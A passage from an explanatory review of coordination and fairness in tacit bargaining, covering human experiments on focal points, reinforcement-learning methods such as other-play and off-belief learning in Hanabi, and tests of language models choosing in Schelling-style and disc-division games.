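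The extra pound goes to whoever happens to sit near the more valuable disc. This fails the test of equal payoffs, as Schelling's puzzle did when it rewarded the player whose sheet already had an X. The disfavoured player still gets £5 instead of risking a mismatch, but the result doesn't show whether people would accept a gap much larger than £1.

In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) told players only their own payoffs, to see whether preventing comparison would help. Players failed to ignore this information even though it couldn't help them coordinate, and the cues had only small effects on their success.

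The 2025 experiment changed one rule to test whether players reason as a team. Each player now kept any disc that only they had claimed, whereas before, a dispute over one disc had cancelled everything. Under the new rule, claiming every disc could never lower a player's own payoff, whatever the other player did. Suppose each player has a £5 disc nearby. If one claims both discs and the other claims only the nearer one, the first player still gets £5 and the other gets nothing. If both claim both discs, neither gets anything. A player who makes the best reply to the other's choice therefore has no reason to claim less than everything, while a team would want each player to claim only their share.

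One hundred people played 24 of these games. Between 35% and 63% of players claimed everything, depending on the game, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed one of the shares in the most equal efficient division, and players were significantly more likely to claim near discs than far ones. This supports team reasoning for a large part of the sample, though a player loses nothing by holding back when the other player claims the remaining discs. Some players did not take the advantage that location gave them, which suggests that they cared about more than following the cue.

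### Equality, efficiency and entitlement

Payoffs can also provide focal points, but that makes it harder to tell why people choose an outcome. Someone who picks an equal split may expect others to pick it or prefer equality. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* therefore treats labels as cleaner evidence for focal points, since few people care whether an option is called X or Y.

It also reports a simple conflict between equality and efficiency, from a 2016 experiment by Bett and colleagues. Two players had to choose the same payoffs, either (7,6) or (6,6), without talking. Choosing (7,6) gives the first player more and the second the same, but it is less equal. In both roles, 60% chose the larger total, (7,6), and 40% chose the equal split, (6,6). Two such players match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, barely better than the 50% they would get by choosing at random.

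When players chose between (7,6) and an equal but smaller payoff such as (5,5), the overwhelming majority chose (7,6), which made both players better off. The choice is harder when the larger total leaves one player worse off, as with (9,5) against (6,7). According to the 2020 review, no known experiments had tested simple games of this kind.

In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) gave players three equilibria, two of which were mirror images of each other. The third was the best choice for a team because it was the only one both players could identify uniquely. If the payoffs are (10,5), (5,10) and (7,7), for example, players who aim for one of the first two can't tell which one to choose. Faillo and colleagues found that people were more likely to reason as a team when the third equilibrium was more equal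 than the others, and less likely when the others were better for both players, as with (10,10), (10,10) and (9,9).

Equality can also compete with a sense of entitlement. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, each player received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10 as a set but nothing separately, so players usually had to pool their cards. Each then demanded a share, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than £10.

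| Aces held | Demanded £5 | Other common demands |
|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | £2.50 (33%) |
| Two | 95% | |
| Three | 52% | £6 (24%), £7.50 (12%) |

When each player had two aces, nearly everyone demanded half of the £10. When one player had one ace and the other had three, a third of the one-ace players demanded only £2.50, but few of their opponents demanded £7.50. The opponents' caution was sensible, since a demand for £7.50 would fail against the 48% of one-ace players who demanded £5. As a result, some money went unclaimed. Although the cards were dealt at random, they affected how much people thought they could demand.

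People's idea of an equal split depends on what they know. In experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues began in 1979, pairs negotiated over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of winning a prize. The two players' prizes could differ. If one could win $20 and the other $5, 50 tickets each would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. Their expected winnings would be equal, at $4 each, if the first player took 20 tickets and the second took 80.

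Nash's solution gives each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes are, because it ignores the scale of each player's payoffs. Pairs often agreed on this split when each player knew only their own prize. When both players knew both prizes, agreements often moved towards equal expected money. A 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. When that player didn't, pairs tended to split the tickets equally. The player with the larger prize therefore benefited from the other's ignorance, even though both might have called the split equal.

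Negotiation can also reduce the influence of the discs' location, because people who can test and revise their claims have less need to rely on it. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, let players at the bargaining table negotiate in real time before a deadline. In some layouts, claiming the nearest discs would have produced an unequal or inefficient division. The players strongly tended to agree on divisions that were efficient and as equal as possible.

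### Who benefits from talk

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested one-way and two-way messages in their 1989 experiment on the Battle of the Sexes. Two-way messages helped much less than one-way messages, which almost eliminated mismatches.

Their 1993 experiment shows how the gains from one-way talk are divided. Each player got 600 points in their favourite equilibrium and 200 in the other. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports how often pairs reached the first player's favourite:

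| Version of the game | First player's favourite |
|---|---|
| No messages | 19% |
| First player moves first, but the second can't see the move | 62% |
| First player can take 100 points for each instead of playing | 63% |
| First player can send a non-binding message | 96% |

The mixed equilibrium predicts the figure of 19%, since the first player insists with probability 3/4 and the second gives way with probability 1/4. Each player expects 150 points in that equilibrium. With one-way messages, the first player (the speaker) averaged at least 0.96 × 600 = 576 points and the second at least 0.96 × 200 = 192. Both therefore gained compared with the mixed equilibrium, but the speaker gained about ten times as much.

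The middle rows show that a player can gain an advantage without saying anything. Moving first, or having the option to take 100 points, singled out one player and made that player's preferred equilibrium focal. Neither feature should matter, since the second player cannot see the first move and even the worse equilibrium gives 200 points. A designer who lets one agent act first, or gives it an extra option, may favour that agent even if the change looks harmless.

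### Taking turns

People who meet repeatedly can take turns winning so that the same person doesn't always win. *The formation of social conventions in real-time environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016) tested whether they do so more easily when they can see each other move. Pairs repeatedly competed for a larger and a smaller reward, and got nothing if both went for the same one. In one condition, players committed to a choice at the start of each round. In the other, they moved towards the rewards in real time and could change direction as they watched each other.

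Pairs who could watch each other wasted less and shared the gains more evenly. They also settled into more stable patterns when the gap between the two rewards was large. A large gap gave players a stronger reason to establish a rule, such as taking turns, and keep to it. When the gap was small, they could settle each round separately by swerving when the other player looked determined. Hawkins and Goldstone measured each player's share, among other things, so the results concern fairness as well as coordination.

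Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, gave pairs a coloured dice that both could see, as another way to share. One player was red and the other blue, and each decided in every round whether to press a button. With typical payoffs, a player who pressed alone got 7 points and the other got 3. If neither pressed, each got 1, and if both pressed, each got 0.

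In the mixed equilibrium, each player presses with probability 2/3 and expects 2.33 points. They can average 5 points each if exactly one of them presses each time and both press equally often. They could do this by alternating, or by each pressing only when the dice shows their own colour. Pressing only on the other player's colour would work equally well.

Like the coin in the corridor, the dice makes the players' totals depend more on luck than alternation does. Over 30 rounds, strict alternation gives each player 150 points. With a dice that is equally likely to show red or blue, each player's expected total is also 150, but the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 22 points.

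Le Pargneux and colleagues recruited 125 people for a first experiment and 133 for a second. Pairs played 30 rounds without communicating, and saw each other's choice after every round. In the first experiment, two of the dice's six faces were yellow and so favoured neither player. Participants started with 3 points, and each point was worth a penny. They earned an average bonus of £0.97, or roughly 3 points a round, which is better than the mixed equilibrium but well below the 5 that a perfect plan would give.

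The researchers compared several models of how people chose. In their own model, a player keeps track of when the partner tends to press, such as on odd rounds or on red ones, and holds back at those times. It reproduced 67.0% of choices in the first experiment, compared with 61.5% for a simple learning model that repeats choices that have been rewarded. On one measure of fit, the researchers' model was best for 36 participants and the learning model for 30. On another, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, the learning model was best for 30 and the researchers' model for 24. People seem to have played in different ways, with only some looking for a joint plan.

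Following a joint plan also doesn't guarantee a fair share. If one partner always presses, the model predicts that the other will learn never to press, and that the pair will then score 7 and 3 points in every round.

Misyak, Noguchi and Chater's game of bananas and scorpions showed that some conventions don't need a history. But it is easier to invent a signal on the spot when, as in that game, neither side has a reason to prefer a particular meaning.

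### Stakes and samples

Most of these players had only a few dollars or pounds to gain, and some had nothing to gain. The instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* show that people in one game, about Chicago skyscrapers, only had to imagine that they were playing. Players might think harder, or insist more on the outcome they prefer, if a mismatch cost them a month's wages.

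Parravano and Poulsen (2015) addressed part of this concern by repeating the X and Y games with payoffs either divided by ten or multiplied by three. Larger stakes increased coordination on the salient label when payoffs were equal. When payoffs were unequal, the match rate did not vary with the stakes and stayed close to the mixed equilibrium. Indifference to small sums therefore doesn't fully explain the failure to coordinate in the unequal games, at least within this range. Even tripled, the payoffs were too small to show how people behave when a mismatch could injure or bankrupt them.

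The participants also came mostly from a few Western countries, and many were students. Two people from the same university share a language, a calendar and a sense of what is famous, so their match rate may overstate how well strangers from different cultures would coordinate. A convention that seems natural to one group may also be unfair in a way that another group would not accept.

An experiment that Håkan Holm published in 2000 illustrates both problems. Swedish students played the Battle of the Sexes knowing only their partner's gender. Men and women both insisted on their favourite outcome more often against women than against men, and pairs coordinated better than they would have in the mixed-strategy equilibrium. When a man played with a woman, the woman therefore tended to get the smaller payoff. Holm found the same pattern in a second Swedish experiment that used fictitious names,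 but in an American sample only the women behaved this way.

The cue fails when two women meet, since both then have more reason to insist. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* adds that the players may have been acting on their attitudes to men and women, as well as using gender to coordinate. An experiment could separate these two effects only if all the players knew that the labels "male" and "female" had nothing to do with anyone's real gender.

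## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Agents trained by *reinforcement learning* usually start without the shared language and culture that the people in these experiments could draw on. Such an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. It learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

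### How self-play creates private conventions

Suppose two copies of an agent each pull one of ten levers and get a reward of 1 if they choose the same one. The average reward for pulling a lever is then the probability that the other copy pulls it. Each lever's probability starts near 0.1, but random initialization makes one lever slightly more likely than the rest. Pulling that lever brings slightly more reward, so the agent learns to pull it more often, which raises its reward further, until both copies pull it every time. A second training run with a different random initialization usually ends on a different lever.

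In the lever game that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, two agents are paid only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine, because they can reliably match on any lever and those pay more. Two agents from separate training runs then match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 if both had pulled the tenth lever, the only one they could both identify without shared labels.

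The same thing happens in *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game that researchers often use as a test. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The team scores up to 25 points by playing the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

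### Other-play

Other-play changes the training so that private conventions of this kind stop paying off:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave it unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the reorderings of the nine equal levers.
2. Before each training game, the computer draws a random relabelling for each agent. One agent's "lever 4" may be the other's "lever 7".
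3. The agents play and learn as in ordinary self-play.

The agent looks for the policy π that maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where J is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling. An agent that always pulls its own "lever 4" earns an average of 1/9, even with a copy of itself. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so an agent that pulls it earns 0.9 both in training and with a stranger trained by the same method.

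In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 permutations of the five colours. Adding other-play to the self-play agents raised their average score with partners they had not trained with from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict which cards they could safely play gave an average of 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In comparisons of games with the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15, worse in 3 and equally well in 2. The sample was small, but the result suggests that avoiding arbitrary conventions helps with human partners as well as with artificial ones.

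*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) moved the idea from the training games into the network, by allowing only policies that treat symmetric options alike. Both versions require the designer to know the symmetries, and neither removes every private convention. One of Hu and colleagues' agents, for example, used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are permuted.

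Other-play also can't help agents coordinate when their only options are two mirror images with the same reward. Agents that move only once must then choose at random, as they would under any other method that ignores labels.

### Several policies can be equally good

More rounds let agents build a convention as they play, but this creates a new problem. Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with a two-round game in which each agent chooses one of two levers. In each round, the agents score 1 if they choose the same lever and -1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round.

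Under other-play, both agents choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they mismatch, they choose at random again. Each plan has an expected reward of 0 in the first round and 1/2 in the second, and no plan does better. But if one agent repeats and the other switches after matching in the first round, they always mismatch in the second, so their expected reward is −1/2. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate training runs learned the two plans about equally often. They suggest that ties like this may partly explain why agents trained with plain other-play scored over 8 points lower in Hanabi with strangers than with their training partners.

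Treutlein and colleagues used a tie-breaking function to select policies that would coordinate. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a fixed function and keeps the one with the highest score. In the experiments, all the designers used the same function, a neural network with random weights, and the selected policies coordinated almost perfectly. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that the method is optimal when players share an algorithm but no labels.

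They did not regard this as a solution to zero-shot coordination. Designers who agree on a random network are agreeing on an arbitrary convention, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. A preference for simple plans would be a more natural tie-breaker, and would favour repeating over switching, but designers would still have to share it. In another of their games, the only difference between the two agents is that one has an extra task at the end. Under other-play, this irrelevant difference determines which agent must change levers after a mismatch. It doesn't matter which agent changes when the reward is shared, but if the agent that changed levers incurred a penalty, the same difference would determine which agent had to bear it.

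Treutlein and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which designers may share the general idea of an algorithm but no code, parameters or random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network design and learning schedule, trained each version eight times on the cooperative card game *Yokai*, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 when paired with separately trained agents from the same version and 4.85 when paired with agents from a different one. Small programming choices therefore seem to matter little, at least in this game. However, the same team wrote all the versions, which probably differ less than versions written by rival companies would.

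### Off-belief learning

Much of the difficulty in Hanabi is interpreting a partner's actions. A player who receives a hint that a card is green learns its color, whoever gives the hint. The player may also infer that the card is safe to play, but only if the partner uses hints that way. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) separated these two kinds of information in *Off-Belief Learning* by having agents treat the past and the future differently.

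The method starts with a policy that acts completely at random. The learning agent interprets every past action as if this random policy had chosen it, so it learns from the action only what the rules imply and nothing about the partner's intentions. It then picks the action that is best if everyone plays sensibly from now on, which gives the level 1 policy. At level 2, the agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, and further levels continue in the same way. Hu and colleagues proved that a given starting policy leads to only one policy at the next level, so independent designers should arrive at the same policies.

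They illustrated the method with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light with no penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

Self-play agents use the light as a code. Half the runs learn "on means cat" and half learn "on means dog", so agents from different runs score 10 or −10 when paired, and average about 0. If Bob is a level 1 off-belief agent, he learns nothing from the light, because he assumes Alice acts at random and would switch it on for either pet. He would decline to guess, so the light is worth only 0.5. Removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so Alice removes it.

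Ordinary level-k reasoning does not lead to this solution. A level 1 Alice expects Bob to act at random even after he has seen the pet. His three options then average (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17, so giving up 5 for the barrier does not seem worthwhile, and she ends the game for 1.

In Hanabi, level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points with copies of themselves and 20.85 with partners they had not trained with. Level 4 agents averaged 24.10 and 23.76, respectively. With an agent that imitated human games, level 4 agents scored 16.76, while agents trained with other-play scored 8.55.

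Off-belief learning gives no such help in the corridor if both robots commit at the same moment, because there is no past action to interpret and the method becomes ordinary self-play. The designers can avoid this by fixing the order of the two moves and hiding the first until both are complete, but the order they choose may change the outcome. The method also assumes a shared reward.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how heavily these agents and human players rely on conventions. For each card played in Hanabi, they calculated the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracted the actual failure rate. Level 1 agents failed 1.6 percentage points less often than calculated, level 5 agents 21.7 points less often, and people 26.2 points less often. Most of the remaining human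 advantage came from hints that indicate a card other than the ones they touch, which no level of agent learned to use much. The human players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so more steps of reasoning might never reproduce what they know.

### Newer methods, and partners from elsewhere

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets agents read each other's attention during the game, so that two agents facing identical options can converge on the one they are both attending to. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, instead change the training by blocking some of the game's states. This creates many virtual versions of the game, which expose the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners. They report good results with human partners too.

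The lever game shows a limit of training with varied partners. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to suit a population of self-play agents would choose among the nine levers that give a reward of 1, because its partners choose those levers. It would still match its partner only one time in nine.

The largest recent improvement came from programs written by language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a model the rules of a game, two hours, and tools for running and revising its code. They told it to write a program that would work with independently written partners, but the model could test the program only in self-play. Each run started from scratch with differently worded instructions. In six kitchens of the cooking game *Overcooked V2*, other-play agents averaged between −11 and 62 points with unfamiliar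 partners, while programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged between 137 and 211.

The results depended on the instructions as well as the model. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies of themselves and their scores with strangers. Similar training data may also explain some of the models' success, because it gives them a common background that agents trained from scratch lack. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. Hayler and colleagues had found that programs written in a single attempt by older models coordinated poorly even in simple games.

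*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes partners trained with the same algorithm from those trained with a different one. Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results show how much this distinction matters. The last two columns below give scores with bots trained on human games and with a bot that follows conventions published by human players.

| Method | With itself | Same method, separate run | Bots trained on human games | Bot with published conventions |
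|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with strong pressure to keep exploring | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions in writing | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The method in the second row, by Forkel and colleagues, rewards agents for keeping their choices varied during training. Agents from separate runs then agree almost perfectly with each other, but when paired with bots trained on human games, they do worse than agents trained by plain self-play. Agents trained by the same method can thus converge on a convention that no one else uses. The last two methods avoid this because they start from a written description of what the partner does.

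An agent can also learn a convention by observing the group that uses it. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) gave agents a small sample of behaviour from the group they were about to join. The agents trained by self-play as usual, but the training also favoured acting as the group had in the sample. A few observations can be enough because self-play already finds policies that work, and the sample only has to indicate which one the group uses. For example, seeing a single car drive on the left is good evidence of which side to use. An agent that learns this way also adopts any unfairness in the convention, such as a custom that newcomers wait.

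### Agents with different ideas of fairness

The methods described so far reward all players equally, so their results are evidence only about coordination. Stastny and colleagues studied learning agents whose interests conflict. They argue that earlier work on cooperation mostly used games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone could accept, and that methods that succeed in those games can fail when there are several cooperative outcomes and the players prefer different ones.

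They describe each designer's idea of fairness as a *welfare function*, a formula such as the sum of the payoffs or the smaller payoff. Agents trained on different welfare functions can end up in the normative disagreement described earlier. In the game with equilibria worth (4,1) and (2,2), each agent cooperates with a copy of itself, but the two agents get nothing when they play each other. Repeating the game may not help, because agents that punish a partner who stops cooperating, as in tit-for-tat, will punish each other for following different norms.

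As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* policies, which can follow more than one welfare function and adapt to what the partner does. These policies significantly increased cooperation in the experiments but could not remove the problem entirely, because an agent that accepts more norms is also easier to exploit.

Suppose each designer decides whether their agent will insist on the norm that favours it or accept either norm. Also suppose that if both agents accept either norm, they choose between the two by tossing a fair coin.

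| | Second agent insists on (2,2) | Second agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent insists on (4,1)** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First agent is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If the second agent is flexible, the first designer gains by making the first agent stubborn, getting 4 instead of 3. The second designer has the same incentive if the first agent is flexible, getting 2 instead of 1.5. In each of the two stable outcomes, one agent is stubborn and the other is flexible, and the designers disagree about which outcome is better. Flexible agents avoid some failures, but the designers face the original conflict again when they decide how flexible to make them.

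Messages let an agent state its proposal, so its partner doesn't have to infer it from moves. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) combined a reinforcement-learning algorithm with the ability to send and respond to cheap talk. The resulting agent played repeated games with people whose interests partly conflicted with its own, and it cooperated with them at levels that rivalled cooperation between people. However, when a game has several cooperative outcomes, the cooperation rate doesn't show who gained more.

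### Equal totals without taking turns

Agents that meet repeatedly could take turns instead of choosing between (4,1) and (2,2), or between "A first" and "B first". Pairs of people sometimes do this in the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether simple learning agents would do the same when competing for one resource.

In each round, between two and ten agents approach a prize, and each repeatedly decides whether to move forward or stay. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If some but not all arrive together, each gets a small share, such as 100 divided by the number of agents in the game. If all arrive together, they get nothing. The agents used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and corrects the entries after every move. They could see each other's positions and, in some versions, who had won the previous round.

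A common measure, *reward fairness*, divides the smallest total reward by the largest, so 1 means equal totals. With five agents that remembered the previous winner, reward fairness was 0.96. It also exceeded 0.9 in many other versions but was 0.64 in one with three agents.

The group's own measure scores every window of n consecutive rounds, where n is the number of agents. If each round has a single winner, a window with f different winners scores (f/n)², and ties lower the score. The final score is the average over all windows, so perfect rotation gets 1. The following example compares the two measures for three agents over 3,000 rounds, with a single winner in each round.

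| Who wins | Reward fairness | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C in strict rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A random agent each time | About 0.95 | About 0.53 |
| A and B alternately, C never | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| A for 1,000 rounds, then B, then C | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The last row gets a perfect fairness ratio because totals ignore timing, as in the earlier comparison of AAAABBBB with ABABABAB. The third row gets its result because the ratio, as Papadopoulos and colleagues define it, includes only agents with a positive reward, so an agent that never wins anything is left out. Shared prizes can also make the ratio misleading, since agents that keep colliding may collect similar small amounts without ever taking turns.

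The Q-learning agents scored worse on alternation than agents that moved at random. Two agents scored 0.32, against 0.49 for random play, and five scored 0.06, against 0.24. Ten agents scored 0.05, against 0.11, which Papadopoulos and colleagues equate to about two agents taking turns while the other eight never win. Two agents playing at random had a fairness ratio of 0.97, measured by sole wins, so a ratio above 0.9 does not show that agents have learned to share.

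The scores rose early in training, when the agents still made many random moves, and then fell below the random level as they settled into fixed habits. Papadopoulos and colleagues give several reasons. An agent that gives way earns nothing immediately and is rewarded only if the others later give way in return. The others are also changing their behaviour, and nothing in the game indicates whose turn it is. The agents' tables could represent rotation, but the agents did not find it.

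The experiment covers one game and one set of learning parameters, and the prize game is harsher than the corridor game, where the robot that waits still gets 1. A deep-learning version with three agents did no better. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla in which two agents learned to alternate in a related game after the designers made them weigh losses more heavily than gains.

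## Language models choosing once, without communication

A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may already share many of the associations that lead people to Grand Central Station or the number 1. The agents in the lever game, by contrast, had to build their conventions from rewards alone. The language model reads a description of a game and states its choice, usually with no training on that game. If it chooses only once and can't exchange messages, any agreement with its partner has to come from what they already have in common.

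### Schelling's kind of question, put to models

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. The tasks were the same as in the experiments with people (pick an option, guess a partner's pick, or coordinate with a partner), except that the partner was another model. They asked each question 90 times, using three random orders of the options.

The researchers scored the answers by multiplying the coordination index by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and full agreement on one of five options scores 5. The table gives average scores for people, for three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and for two Qwen models with 72 billion. For the last two columns, the researchers added a prompt about local culture.

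| City and task | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
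| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The models' biggest advantage over people is in picking, where nobody is trying to match. People pick what they like, and their tastes differ, while the models give much the same answers each time. When people had to coordinate instead, their score rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while the models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from the low variety of their answers, not from reasoning about what a partner would choose.

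Mixing different kinds of model reduces agreement. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam tasks, but people clearly beat them at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham tasks. The paper also describes people as ahead of single families on those Nottingham tasks, but this doesn't fit the Llama scores in its table. It seems safest to treat people and models from the same family as roughly equal on them.

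### What stands out to a model

Some of the Nottingham questions show where the models go wrong.

| Options | People mostly chose | Models tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | One of two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first in the list |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
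| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Chocolate |

When they had to coordinate on the question about prizes, people scored 4.33 and the models scored 2.71. The models scored slightly higher, at 2.80, when they were only picking.

Aharon and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the options by why they might stand out: being unique, being the only one without some property, being at an extreme, or being in the middle. People's choices in Nottingham covered most of these categories, but GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, strongly favoured central options. Choosing the middle makes sense if the partner might be counting from the other end, but it doesn't help if the partner picks an option for its associations, such as Saturday night.

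Models can also coordinate well with each other while choosing differently from people. When the researchers advised the models to choose an option entirely different from the others, they nearly always answered the question about places with Ontario, the only option outside the United States. The models agreed with each other about as well as people did, scoring 2.86 when coordinating, compared with 2.88 for people. But people had mostly chosen Florida, so a person paired with one of these models would usually have failed to match it.

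The researchers tested this directly by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. On the coordination tasks, the mixed group scored lower than people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Since a mixed group still contains many pairs of people, the drop for a person paired with a model is probably larger.

### Local knowledge and longer reasoning

For the culture prompt, the researchers told the model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and to choose what someone from there would like. This raised the scores of both families on every task in the table. On the question about days, the models now nearly always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74 when coordinating. The loss from mixing people with GPT-oss-120B fell to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

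The prompt reminds the model to think about culture, but it also replaces "another LLM" with a human partner from a named city. The gain therefore shows that the models have useful local knowledge, but not that they would use it at the right times without the prompt. This knowledge can also lead to worse choices. Most people chose 2000 from the list of years, but with the prompt and a high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

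Longer reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The researchers varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models and read the larger one's logs. That model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list, which does not help players coordinate when each sees a different order. None of these questions involves a conflict of interest, so they test only coordination. The same is true of an informal matching test of five models posted on the forum LessWrong.

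### Dividing discs with a person

Aharon and colleagues used a version of the bargaining table, a game that shows who gains. A Blue player and an Orange player each assign every disc on a 9 × 9 board to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it.

Two players can assign one disc in four ways, so k discs allow 4^k joint choices. The paper gives 2^(k+1), which is right only for a single disc. The players agree in two of the four cases, so they agree on every disc in 2^k of the joint choices. Each of these is an equilibrium, because a player who changes an assignment alone turns an agreement into a loss.

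One of the games has five discs worth 3, 3, 3, 1 and 2, so it has 1,024 joint choices and 32 equilibria. If each disc goes to the nearer player, both get 6. In two other equilibria, one player gets all 12 and the other gets nothing. If both players claim every disc, each loses 2.4.

The researchers paired a GPT-oss model with choices that 93 students made for a 2020 study by Mizrahi and colleagues. The totals below cover ten games with discs worth 104 altogether.

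| Blue player | Orange player | Blue gets | Orange gets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | Person | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Person | GPT-oss | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer player | Person | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | Person | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Claims every disc | Claims every disc | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

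Orange does better than Blue whether the model plays Blue or Orange, and also when both players are people, so the gap seems to come mostly from the layouts. Averaged over the two positions, the model gets 31.3 and its human partner gets 29.7, which is nearly fair if fairness means equal payoffs. The person also does better with the model than with another person, as two people average 25.7 each. Still, both sides did better under the simple rule of giving each disc to the nearer player.

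Measuring only the model's own payoff would have missed the improvement from GPT-oss-20B to the much larger GPT-oss-120B. With no special instructions, both models earned 28.5 as Blue, but the human partner's total rose from 18.8 with the smaller model to 32.0 with the larger one.

This restraint lowered the model's payoff. Against the same students, a program that claimed every disc earned 37.5, over 8 points more than the model, while the students lost money. When the researchers told GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff, it did not claim every disc, and it earned 27.3 while its partner earned 31.5. Training a model to win this game against people could well make it less fair.

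### A light that means cat, or dog

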